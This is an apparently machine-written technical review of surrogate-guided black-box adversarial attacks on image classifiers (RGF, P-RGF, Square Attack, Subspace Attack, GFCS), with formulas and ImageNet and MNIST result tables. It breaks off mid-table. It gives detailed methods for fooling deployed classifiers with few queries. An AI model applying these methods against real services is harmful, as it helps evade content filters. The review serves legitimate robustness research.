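# Using surrogate models to cut the number of queries in black-box adversarial attacks

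## How query attacks work and why they need so many queries

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes, where a change too faint for a person to notice can cause a wrong answer. An attacker who has the network's internal parameters (its weights) can find such a change easily, using calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. But many deployed classifiers are available only through an interface that returns nothing but an answer, so the attacker has to submit a picture, read the answer, adjust the picture and submit it again. Each submission is a query, and the simplest attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for one picture.

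One way to save queries to the target model, the classifier under attack, is to use a surrogate model. This is a different network, often public, whose weights the attacker can use freely. Networks that do similar tasks tend to share weaknesses, so the attacker can use the surrogate to choose promising search directions and then correct them by querying the target. How much a surrogate helps depends on how many queries the attack needs without one.

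### The attack as an optimisation problem

An image is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Write x for the image, y for its correct class and f(x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, state the attacker's problem in the standard way:

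maximise f(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an l2 budget allows a few large changes or many small ones. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a common l-infinity budget of 0.05 lets every value in the image change at once by up to a twentieth of its range.

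An attacker who can compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, usually solves this by projected gradient descent (PGD). The image moves a short step η along the gradient, and if it has left the permitted region, a projection puts it back at the nearest permitted point:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + η·g(t)]

Under the l2 norm, g is the gradient scaled to length one. Under l-infinity, it is the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the same amount. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to reach one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can stop at any wrong class.

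Defenders use the same procedure in adversarial training, which *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) describes as a minimax game. An inner loop perturbs each training image to raise the loss, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower it. Small perturbations then fool the network less often. Some other defences only hide the gradient, for instance by inserting non-differentiable operations, and attackers have broken them by approximating the gradient. For the purpose of measuring attacks, a robust target is one that resists strong attacks that use its gradients.

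### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full (white-box) access to the model computes gradients directly. Each query returns the class scores or a loss value in a score-based attack, and only the top class in a label-only attack.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when it sees less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05. An attack succeeded if the image was misclassified as intended within the budget and the query limit. With all the class scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top class and its score, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6%. With only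 the label, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate was 90%. The label-only attack needed so many queries because the researchers had to estimate a score by adding random noise to the current image many times and recording how often the classifier returned the desired label. The paper quotes a price of more than $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial content filter, or about $2,400 per million.

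A surrogate model allows a transfer attack, which needs no queries to the target while the attacker prepares the image. The attacker perturbs the image until the surrogate misclassifies it, then submits it to the target, which often misclassifies it too. Huang and Zhang note that transfer attacks do not reach very high success rates and are weak when the attack is targeted. Cheng and colleagues explain that a pure transfer attack cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient gives a direction that does not fool the target. An older remedy was to train the surrogate on the target's outputs. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) judged that this usually takes more queries overall than estimating the target's gradient, though it compares better as the number of images to attack grows, because the attacker trains the surrogate only once.

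### Estimating a gradient from scores

Scores are enough to recover a gradient, at a price. Take any direction v of length one, move the image a small distance σ along it and see how much the loss changes:

[f(x + σv, y) − f(x, y)] / σ

This finite difference approximates the slope of the loss along v. Repeating it for each of the D coordinates gives the whole gradient. Inception-v3 takes inputs of 299×299 pixels in three colours, so D is 268,203. Ilyas and colleagues count 268,204 queries per gradient, one for each coordinate and one for the unchanged image. PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

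Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) settles for much less. The attacker draws q random directions u₁ to u_q of length one, measures the slope along each, multiplies each direction by its slope and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ, y) − f(x, y)) / σ] · uᵢ

Each direction is weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it, and a direction along which the loss falls gets a negative weight, which reverses it. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind the 11,550-query figure, is closely related. It draws each direction u from a Gaussian distribution and queries both x + σu and x − σu. NES is derived from the gradient of the average loss over noisy copies of the image, but in this setting it amounts to finite differences along random directions.

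How good is such an estimate? The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and the true gradient, 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. Averaged over all possible draws, ĝ equals the true gradient divided by D, so there is no systematic error in its direction. The trouble is scatter. If the true gradient has length one, the expected squared length of ĝ is 1/(qD) + (1 − 1/q)/D², and almost all of that lies at right angles to the gradient. Dividing the square of the useful part, 1/D², by this total gives

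expected squared cosine ≈ q / (D + q − 1)

The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another. Cheng and colleagues report that it works well in practice, and they use its square root as the expected cosine. If the attacker makes the q directions perpendicular to one another, the expected squared cosine is exactly q/D, which is close to the formula's value when q is small.

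For a standard 224×224 colour image, D is 150,528. With q = 50, the squared cosine is 50/150,577, or about 0.00033, and the cosine is about 0.018, so the estimate is 89 degrees away from the true gradient. For a single step, raising the cosine to 0.1 takes about 1,500 queries, and raising it to 0.5 takes about 50,000. A surrogate whose gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the target's would give an equally accurate direction without those 1,500 queries.

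### Why a poor estimate is still useful

Attacks succeed even with a gradient estimate that is 89 degrees off, partly because classifiers are fragile. Ilyas and colleagues took one l-infinity step of size 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, giving a random 20% of the coordinates the correct sign and the rest a random sign, and the classifier got more than 60% of the pictures wrong. But the cosine between the step's sign vector and the correct one was about 0.2, which is still about ten times what 50 queries provide, so the rest of the explanation must be that attacks take many steps.

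Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, analyze how many queries are needed over many steps. If the slope of the loss changes smoothly, a step of the right length along an imperfect direction is sure to improve the loss by an amount proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the true gradient. With q perpendicular random directions the squared cosine is q/D, so the number of steps needed grows as D/q. Each step uses q queries, so the q cancels and the total number of queries is proportional to D, whether the attacker takes many rough steps or a few careful ones. The proof covers only convex losses, those with a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is only a guide for real attacks.

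Experiments are consistent with this analysis. In the 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues ran plain RGF with q = 50 and no surrogate, under an l2 budget of √(0.001·D), which is 16.4 for Inception-v3. The attack succeeded on 97.7% of images, with an average of 1,309 queries per success, or roughly 26 steps. Each step had length 2 and, by the formula, a cosine of about 0.014. If the gradient had kept its direction throughout, 26 such steps would have moved the image about 0.7 units along it and about 10 units sideways, because the sideways errors point in random directions and partly cancel, while the small forward components add up. Most of the perturbation is still wasted, which suggests that a tight budget should hurt a poor estimate more than a good one.

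### Priors that need no surrogate

Since the choice of q does not help, the savings have to come from a prior, which is advance knowledge about the gradient. *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the gradient could be any vector, but also points out that real gradients have structure. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 in the paper's measurements. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so replacing the values in each small tile with their average changes the gradient's direction surprisingly little. Using tiles of k×k pixels reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

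Their method borrows from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which one learns only the outcome of the choice made. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient at the coarse resolution of the tiles. In each round, the attacker shifts the estimate slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, uses one query on each version to see which raises the loss more, and corrects the estimate accordingly. The attacker then moves the image a step along the estimate and carries the estimate over to the next round. On Inception-v3, with an l-infinity constraint and a limit of 10,000 queries, the failure rate fell from 22.2% for NES to 4.6%, and the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,117.

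The tiles seem the more dependable of the two priors. When Cheng and colleagues reran the bandit attack on Inception-v3 under their l2 budget, the version that only carried its gradient estimate forward succeeded less often than plain RGF (92.4% against 97.7%) and used more queries on average (1,560 against 1,309). With tiles added, it succeeded 97.2% of the time and averaged 874 queries.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and no gradients. It proposes a change, tests it with one query, and keeps it only if the classifier's margin for the correct class shrinks. In the l-infinity version, the image starts out covered in vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full ε in every colour channel. Each proposal then picks a square at a random position and resets the shift inside it to plus or minus ε, channel by channel. The squares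 start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels on a side for a 224×224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

The square shape matters because most of these classifiers begin with small square filters that slide across the image, and a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, while changing squares with one sign per channel took 73. Square Attack's proposals therefore also build in a prior, about how the networks process images. On Inception-v3, it failed on 0.3% of images and averaged 197 queries, while the bandit attack in the same comparison failed on 3.4% and averaged 957. Anyone proposing a method that needs a surrogate has to justify the surrogate against this baseline.

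### How query counts mislead

Papers usually report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. An attack that fails on every difficult image can therefore appear to need few queries. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' l2-norm comparison on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 651, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647.

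Huang and Zhang propose a correction. If attack i succeeds on a share sᵢ of images with an average of qᵢ queries, the best attack in the comparison succeeds on a share s_max, and the query limit is q\*, the corrected average is

[(s_max − sᵢ)·q\* + sᵢ·qᵢ] / s_max

The formula charges the full limit for each image by which an attack falls short of the best one, and nothing for failures beyond that. Applied to the l-infinity results from *Prior Convictions*, with their limit of 10,000, it separates two attacks that the usual average makes look equal:

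| Attack on Inception-v3 | Failure rate | Average over own successes | Average on images NES solved | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,260 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,384 |
| Bandits, time prior and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,117 |

The corrected figure depends on the query limit and on which other attacks are in the table, so one paper's figure can't be applied to another paper. Huang and Zhang used a limit of 50,000 queries.

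The average number of queries can be much higher than the median because a few difficult images need thousands. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had an average of 197 and a median of 24. A competing evolutionary method had a slightly lower median, 20, but a higher average, 424. On the VGG-16 classifier, Square Attack's median was 1, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images it solved. Plotting success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose between the two statistics. Huang and Zhang include such a plot, as do Andriushchenko and colleagues.

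Perturbation limits also differ between papers. The tiled bandit attack averaged 874 queries on Inception-v3 when Cheng and colleagues allowed an l2 perturbation of 16.4. It averaged 1,486 and failed more often when Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues also object that the query savings from surrogates leave out the computation needed to train them, which is considerable for ImageNet. This objection is weaker when someone has already published a suitable network.

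## Prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF)

Plain RGF samples its search directions uniformly from the whole image space, so nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the gradient. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues proposed prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), which biases the sampling towards the transfer gradient, the gradient of a surrogate's loss at the same image. P-RGF is a score-based attack and otherwise works much like plain RGF. The surrogate stays fixed, so the attacker uses no queries to train it. How strongly to bias the sampling depends on the alignment α, the cosine of the angle between the transfer gradient and the target's true gradient.

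### Biased sampling

Write v for the transfer gradient scaled to length one. To make a search direction, the attacker draws a random vector, removes its component along v, scales the remainder to length one (call it r) and mixes the two:

u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r

The weight λ ranges from 0, where every direction is perpendicular to v, to 1, where every direction is v. Plain RGF corresponds to λ = 1/D, which gives v no more weight than any other direction.

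The covariance matrix of the draws expresses the same thing:

C = E[uuᵀ] = λ·vvᵀ + [(1 − λ)/(D − 1)]·(I − vvᵀ)

For any unit vector w, wᵀCw is the average squared component of the draws along w. P-RGF assigns a share λ of the total to v and divides the rest equally among the D − 1 directions perpendicular to v, because the attacker has no reason to favour one over another.

Choosing λ requires a measure of how good the resulting estimate ĝ is. Cheng and colleagues use the expected squared distance to the true gradient ∇f, after multiplying ĝ by whatever non-negative number b makes that distance smallest. The rescaling is there because PGD normalises the estimate, so only its direction matters. Their Theorem 1 gives this loss for a differentiable f as the step σ shrinks to zero:

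L(ĝ) = ‖∇f‖² − (∇fᵀC∇f)² / [(1 − 1/q)·∇fᵀC²∇f + (1/q)·∇fᵀC∇f]

The proof assumes a small σ, so that a query along u returns the slope u·∇f and each term in the average is (u·∇f)u. The mean of such a term is C∇f, and because u has unit length, its mean squared length is ∇fᵀC∇f. Averaging q independent terms leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by q, which produces the denominator. Minimising over b then gives the full expression. The subtracted part, divided by ‖∇f‖², is the approximate expected squared cosine between ĝ and the gradient. For plain RGF, this ratio equals q/(D + q − 1).

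### The optimal weight

Putting the biased C into the theorem and minimising over λ gives a closed formula with three regimes:

- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) if α² lies between the two limits
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2)

In the lowest regime, the transfer gradient v is no better than a random direction, so the attacker searches other directions. In the highest regime, adding random directions would make the estimate less accurate, so the algorithm returns v itself and skips the q queries.

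For a 224×224 colour image (D = 150,528) and q = 50, the middle regime runs from α ≈ 0.0026 to α ≈ 0.026, above which the method uses the transfer gradient alone. The optimal weight λ* is about 0.025 at α = 0.02 and about 0.17 at α = 0.025, so it stays small over most of this range and then rises sharply. Even a weight of 0.025 is about 3,700 times the share that v would get in plain RGF. Setting λ much higher wastes queries. With α = 0.02 and λ = 0.5, the squared cosine is 0.000405, while v alone would give 0.0004 without any random queries.

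### Estimating the alignment

The attacker cannot compute α directly, because it involves the target's gradient. But α is just the slope of the target's loss along v divided by the length of the gradient. One extra query gives the slope, and its sign shows whether to reverse v. For the length, the attacker measures slopes along S random directions. The average squared slope along a random direction is ‖∇f‖²/D, so

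‖∇f‖ ≈ √[(D/S) · Σ slope²]

Cheng and colleagues set S = 10 and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, because the length changes slowly. This adds about two queries per step.

Estimating the gradient's length from only ten slopes gives a typical error of about 22%, because slopes along random directions in a space this large are nearly normally distributed. This error carries over to α. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the procedure heuristic and asked for an analysis of how its errors affect the gradient estimate. The formulas suggest that the effect is small. For example, if the attacker underestimates the length by 22%, a true α of 0.02 is estimated as 0.026, and the method switches to the transfer gradient alone. The estimate's cosine with the true gradient then falls from about 0.022 to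 0.020, but the attacker saves 50 queries on that step.

### What a transfer gradient is worth in queries

A transfer gradient used alone has squared cosine α², and q random queries give q/(D + q − 1). Setting the two equal and solving for q gives an exchange rate:

q = α²(D − 1) / (1 − α²)

At D = 150,528, an alignment of 0.05 is equivalent to about 377 random queries, and an alignment of 0.1 to about 1,520. These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, and Cheng and colleagues do not report them. The equivalent number of queries grows with image size. For Inception-v3, which has 268,203 inputs, the same two alignments are equivalent to about 672 and 2,709 queries. This equivalence also explains the upper limit in the formula for λ*. A transfer gradient at that limit is equivalent to 2q − 1 random queries, so with q = 50 the method stops drawing random directions once v is equivalent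 to 99 of them.

A cosine similarity of 0.05 is useful even though it means an angle of 87 degrees, because plain RGF would need hundreds of queries at every step to match it. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers thought the average similarities in the paper were too low to be useful.

### Guided Evolutionary Strategies

The same idea had already appeared in a different field. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, wanted to train models whose true gradient is unavailable or too expensive but for which some biased substitute exists. Their method also draws random directions from a stretched distribution, with covariance

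Σ = (a/n)·I + [(1 − a)/k]·UUᵀ

where n is the number of parameters, the k columns of U span the most recent surrogate gradients, and a sets how much of the search goes to the full space. With k = 1 this has the same shape as the matrix C. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge it as similar but independent work that did not deal with adversarial attacks.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found three regimes. For an estimate from a single pair of queries, it is best to ignore the surrogate when its correlation with the gradient is below √(k/n) and to search only along the surrogate when the correlation is above √((k + 4)/(n + 4)). For k = 1 and n = 150,528, these limits are 0.0026 and 0.0058, so close together that the paper calls the trade-off "nearly binary". In P-RGF, the corresponding gap is zero at q = 1 and widens as q grows, because more random queries make the random part of the estimate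 more competitive.

Since the correlation is usually unknown, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fixed a at 1/2 in all their experiments and left estimating it to future work. P-RGF instead measures α during the attack. In a test on quadratic functions with a deliberately biased gradient, the guided method descended quickly at first by following the surrogate, then continued by random search once the surrogate stopped helping.

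### Gradient averaging and subspace projection

In biased sampling, each finite difference measures the slope along a mixture of v and a random direction, and averaging these measurements does not separate the two slopes. Later estimators avoid this weakness by measuring the slope along each direction separately.

In the journal version of the work, Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, present gradient averaging alongside biased sampling; the 2019 paper had it only in an appendix. The attacker runs plain RGF, scales the result to length one and averages it with the transfer gradient:

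ĝ = μ·v + (1 − μ)·ĝ_RGF, with μ* ≈ α/(α + β)

Here β is the expected cosine of the RGF estimate, about √(q/(D + q − 1)). The method weights v and the RGF estimate in proportion to their cosines with the true gradient. Because v's weight μ* never reaches 1, the attacker would always have to make the random queries, so the algorithm returns v alone once μ* passes a cut-off, which was 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41, in the 2019 experiments. With D = 150,528 and q = 50, μ* reaches this cut-off when the cosine between v and the true gradient is about 0.013, half the level at which biased sampling stops querying random directions.

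In 2021, Cheng and colleagues analysed a cleaner estimator, whose form came from earlier work that used the previous gradient estimate as the prior. The attacker makes v and the q random directions perpendicular to one another, measures the slope along each, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds them up. The sum is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace that these directions span. The paper proves that no other direction built from the same measurements has a higher squared cosine with the gradient. The expected value is

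α² + (1 − α²)·q/(D − 1)

This is never below the q/D of plain RGF, whatever the surrogate, and obtaining it takes one additional query per step. A bad surrogate therefore wastes that query but does not reduce the accuracy of a single estimate. A later attack, Prior-OPT, adapts the projection to targets that return only labels.

The table compares the estimators for D = 150,528 and q = 50, where plain RGF has a cosine of 0.018. The figures are again calculated from the formulas, assuming the attacker knows α exactly. Without its cut-off, gradient averaging gives almost the same results as projection.

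| Alignment α | Worth in random queries | λ* | Cosine with biased sampling | Cosine with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 60 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 0.025 | 94 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 377 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 1,520 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

When α is large, random queries add very little accuracy. At α = 0.1, 50 random queries raise the squared cosine from 0.0100 to 0.0103. If progress per step is proportional to the squared cosine, as the 2021 analysis suggests, the attacker makes 3% more progress with a step that uses about 53 queries instead of three. Under the same assumption, a step along v alone, which uses about three queries, makes more progress per query whenever v adds more to the squared cosine than three random queries would. This is already true at α = 0.005. However, this comparison ignores the perturbation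 budget, and when that budget is tight, a more accurate step may justify the extra queries.

The few remaining queries still show whether the target's loss rises or falls along v and when the alignment has dropped too low to rely on.

### Results on ImageNet

In the main test, Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They used q = 50 and the l2 budget of √(0.001·D). The table gives average queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

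| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RGF | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, fixed λ = 0.5 | 1,119 (96.5%) | 710 (97.8%) | 635 (98.7%) |
| P-RGF, fixed λ = 0.05 | 1,021 (97.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 511 (99.3%) |
| P-RGF, optimal λ* | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| Gradient averaging, optimal μ* | 735 (97.9%) | 320 (99.7%) | 250 (99.5%) |
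| Low-resolution RGF | 910 (99.1%) | 372 (100.0%) | 429 (99.7%) |
| Low-resolution P-RGF, optimal λ* | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

P-RGF with the optimal weight cut the average number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. The success rates barely changed, so the averages are comparable. ResNet-50 has the same basic design as the surrogate, which may partly explain why its saving was the largest, but VGG-16 has a different design and its saving was nearly as large.

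The row for λ = 0.05 is included because a reviewer objected that 0.5 was too weak a baseline. The optimal weight λ* still performs much better than 0.05, but the comparison doesn't separate two advantages. P-RGF with λ* weights the surrogate better at each step, and it also skips the random queries whenever λ* = 1, which the fixed versions never do. In theory, gradient averaging gives clearly better estimates than biased sampling at alignments around 0.02, yet it uses only slightly fewer queries. This suggests that skipping matters a good deal, since the quality of the mixture makes little difference if both methods take many of their steps along v alone.

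A reviewer was also puzzled that plain RGF beat NES, which averaged 1,718 queries on Inception-v3, although the two methods are almost the same. A likely reason is that NES uses two queries for every random direction, while RGF uses only one.

Results were similar under the l-infinity budget of 0.05. On Inception-v3, P-RGF lowered the average from 1,565 queries to 979, while the success rate slipped from 94.4% to 93.8%. Relying too heavily on the surrogate hurt performance more under this norm. With λ fixed at 0.5, the success rate dropped to 85.4% and the average query count was no better than plain RGF's. The paper also reports gains against three defended classifiers, none of which relied on adversarial training.

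**Low-resolution directions.** The low-resolution rows add the tile prior from *Prior Convictions*. The attacker draws each random direction as a 50×50 colour pattern, with d = 7,500 values, and enlarges it to the full image by repeating pixels. The transfer gradient keeps its full resolution. The formula for λ* then also depends on A², the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within the subspace of enlarged patterns. The attacker estimates A² in the same way as α. The squared cosine of the random part is about A²·q/(d + q − 1). For example, if the subspace held a quarter of the squared length, 50 queries would give a squared cosine of 0.0017, five times the full-resolution figure for a 224×224 image. The surrogate would then need an alignment of about 0.057 instead of 0.026 before the method used the transfer gradient alone.

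The surrogate contributes less when the random directions are better. When the attacks with and without the surrogate both work at low resolution, the surrogate saves 29% of the queries on Inception-v3, 33% on VGG-16 and 46% on ResNet-50. The surrogate and low-resolution priors therefore overlap to some extent, although using both gave the lowest query counts.

In Cheng and colleagues' attacks on Inception-v3, the transfer gradient was best aligned with the true gradient at the start and became less aligned as the attack went on, and λ* fell with it. The combined estimate kept a higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than the transfer gradient did. The decline may occur because the early steps exhaust the weaknesses that the two networks share, leaving the image in a region where the surrogate already errs and its gradient is only weakly related to the target's. Easy images also finish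 early, so if the later averages cover only unfinished attacks, they describe the images on which the surrogate was least helpful. Either way, a weight chosen at the start would be wrong by the end. This is a stronger reason to measure α repeatedly than the query counts alone.

Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate, appeared five months after P-RGF and is a stronger baseline than plain RGF. Mahmood and Rathbun caution in *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, that results from different papers are not always comparable, but both attacks were compared with the tiled bandit attack in l-infinity tests on Inception-v3. Square Attack needed about a fifth as many queries as the bandit attack in its paper, while low-resolution P-RGF needed about three-quarters as many in its own (812 against 1,099). On this rough comparison, the P-RGF results show that a surrogate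 improves gradient estimation, but not that gradient estimation with a surrogate beats a good random search without one.

### Failure on MNIST

P-RGF can also do much worse than an attack that uses no surrogate. It did so on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when Huang and Zhang tested it alongside their own attack, TREMBA. They made untargeted attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 and a limit of 50,000 queries. The three targets and the surrogate all classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly, and one target, ConvNet1, had the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights. In the table, "transferred start" means that the attack began from an adversarial example made on the surrogate with PGD.

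| Success rate on MNIST | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.9% | 90.3% | 99.98% |
| NES, transferred start | 98.7% | 90.2% | 99.99% |
| P-RGF | 68.5% | 39.9% | 90.4% |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 66.3% | 27.6% | 68.4% |

The surrogate was useful on ConvNet1, where starting NES from a transferred example cut its corrected average from 4,380 queries to 2,113, while P-RGF needed 16,135. A general fault in the P-RGF implementation seems unlikely, since Huang and Zhang describe the method as efficient in their ImageNet tests. They attribute its high query count to gradient information being local and sometimes misleading.

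The small size of the images must be part of the reason. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so 50 random queries would already give a cosine of about 0.24 with the true gradient, and a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would save only eight queries. This could explain why the prior didn't help, but not why P-RGF did far worse than random search, since a correctly weighted prior should do no worse.

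The low-resolution directions are a more likely cause. Huang and Zhang tested the version of P-RGF whose random part can only change pixels in blocks, while NES could change each pixel separately. The strokes of a handwritten digit are only a few pixels wide, so blocks may fit the target's gradient poorly. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2021 that restricting random search to a subspace can make the best solution unreachable. However, an attack can still succeed with a small search space. AutoZOOM, which searches a compressed space produced by an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images), succeeded on 91.2% of images against ConvNet2.

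Starting P-RGF from a transferred example gave worse results than ordinary P-RGF on all three targets, and on FCNet the success rate fell by 22 percentage points. The attacker has already increased the surrogate's loss to produce a transferred example, so the surrogate's gradient may be of little further use there, as it is late in an ImageNet attack. P-RGF would then have to rely on its random directions, which in this version were the coarse blocks. Running the full-resolution version against the same three networks would show whether the blocks caused the worse results.

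## Attacks that let surrogates choose where to search

P-RGF draws random directions and biases them towards a surrogate's gradient, while Subspace Attack and GFCS take every direction from surrogates. BASES uses queries only to decide how to weight several surrogates, and P-BO uses a surrogate to predict the target's loss on images the attacker has not yet submitted. These attacks all rely on networks trained on the same task learning similar functions. This similarity lets the attacker search a few directions, or at most about a thousand, instead of 150,528, but if the functions differ, the search may miss the useful directions entirely.

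### Subspace Attack

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) first measured how much of the image space an attack needs to search. On CIFAR-10, whose small colour images have 3,072 values each, they confined the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions* to m random directions, fixed for each image. The results hardly changed once m exceeded 500. With m = 2,000 and a limit of 2,000 queries, about 10% of attacks failed, much the same as with the whole space. An attack can therefore ignore many directions, but searching a random selection still takes many queries, so they replaced the random directions with the gradients of several surrogates.

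Their attack follows the bandit method, except that the attacker adjusts the running gradient estimate along a surrogate's gradient instead of a random direction. At each step, the attacker picks one surrogate at random and computes its gradient at the current image. Each step takes two queries, regardless of the number of surrogates. Mixing the gradients of all five surrogates at every step took much more computation and averaged 389 queries, compared with 392 when using one random surrogate per step.

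A handful of surrogates may not supply enough search directions, and adding random directions did not help much. Yan and colleagues instead used dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units. Dropout is normally a training technique, but here it makes the same surrogate give a different gradient each time. The share starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to 50%, so short attacks use nearly intact surrogates and long attacks get more varied directions.

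The main tests on CIFAR-10 were untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) and a limit of 10,000 queries. The target in the table was a wide residual network, and the surrogates were five older, simpler designs. Without a surrogate, the bandit attack averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of the images.

| Images used to train the surrogates | Without dropout: average, median, failures | With dropout: average, median, failures |
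|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59, 12, 1.4% | 111, 14, 0.2% |
| 10,000 separate images | 239, 16, 3.2% | 212, 22, 0.3% |
| 2,000 separate images | 519, 48, 9.6% | 392, 60, 0.3% |

Surrogates trained on only 2,000 separate images nearly halved the bandit attack's average query count, provided the attacker used dropout. Surrogates that shared the target's training data were far more useful. This matters for reading later results, because most papers take both the surrogate and the target from public collections of networks trained on the same images. In the top row, the average is higher with dropout, but the medians are nearly equal. The extra 1.2% of images solved with dropout could account for the whole increase if they took about 4,400 queries each.

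On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained three ResNet surrogates on 75,000 images that the target had not seen. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, their attack on Inception-v3 averaged 462 queries and failed on 1.1% of images, while the bandit attack averaged 887 and failed on 4.2%. Square Attack beats the bandit attack by a much wider margin, so these surrogates improved a moderately good search method but probably did not make it beat the best random search.

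### Output-diversified sampling and GFCS

The gradient of the loss is only one of the directions a surrogate can supply. An ImageNet classifier returns 1,000 class scores, and each score has its own gradient. Output-diversified sampling (ODS), which Tashiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines them at random. The attacker draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every class, adds up the surrogate's scores s(x) with those weights w, and scales the gradient of the sum to length one:

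d = ∇(wᵀs(x)) / ‖∇(wᵀs(x))‖

All such directions lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, called the coimage. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) points out that a small step in any direction perpendicular to this space leaves all the surrogate's scores unchanged. For Inception-v3, searching only the coimage excludes at least 267,203 of the 268,203 input dimensions.

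The coimage can be worth searching even if it contains little of the target's gradient. Suppose it contains a share p of the gradient's squared length. If draws are spread evenly over the coimage, which ODS only approximates, the expected squared cosine between a draw and the gradient is p/1,000, compared with 1/268,203 for a draw from the whole image space. The surrogate's directions are therefore better on average when p exceeds about 0.4%.

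Lord and colleagues use ODS as the fallback in an attack called GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The attacker takes the two classes the target ranks highest and uses a surrogate to compute the gradient of the difference between their scores. The attacker moves the image a distance of 2 along that gradient, projects it back if it leaves the permitted region, and uses one query to check whether the gap between the target's top two scores has narrowed. If it has, the attacker keeps the move. Otherwise the attacker tries the opposite direction and then any other surrogates. If all their gradients fail, the attacker draws ODS directions until one works, then returns to gradients of the score difference. P-RGF uses most of its queries to measure slopes before it moves, whereas each GFCS query tests a move that the attacker can keep.

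The main experiment used the same l2 budget and query limit as the P-RGF paper, with 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each target model. The table gives median queries for untargeted attacks with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
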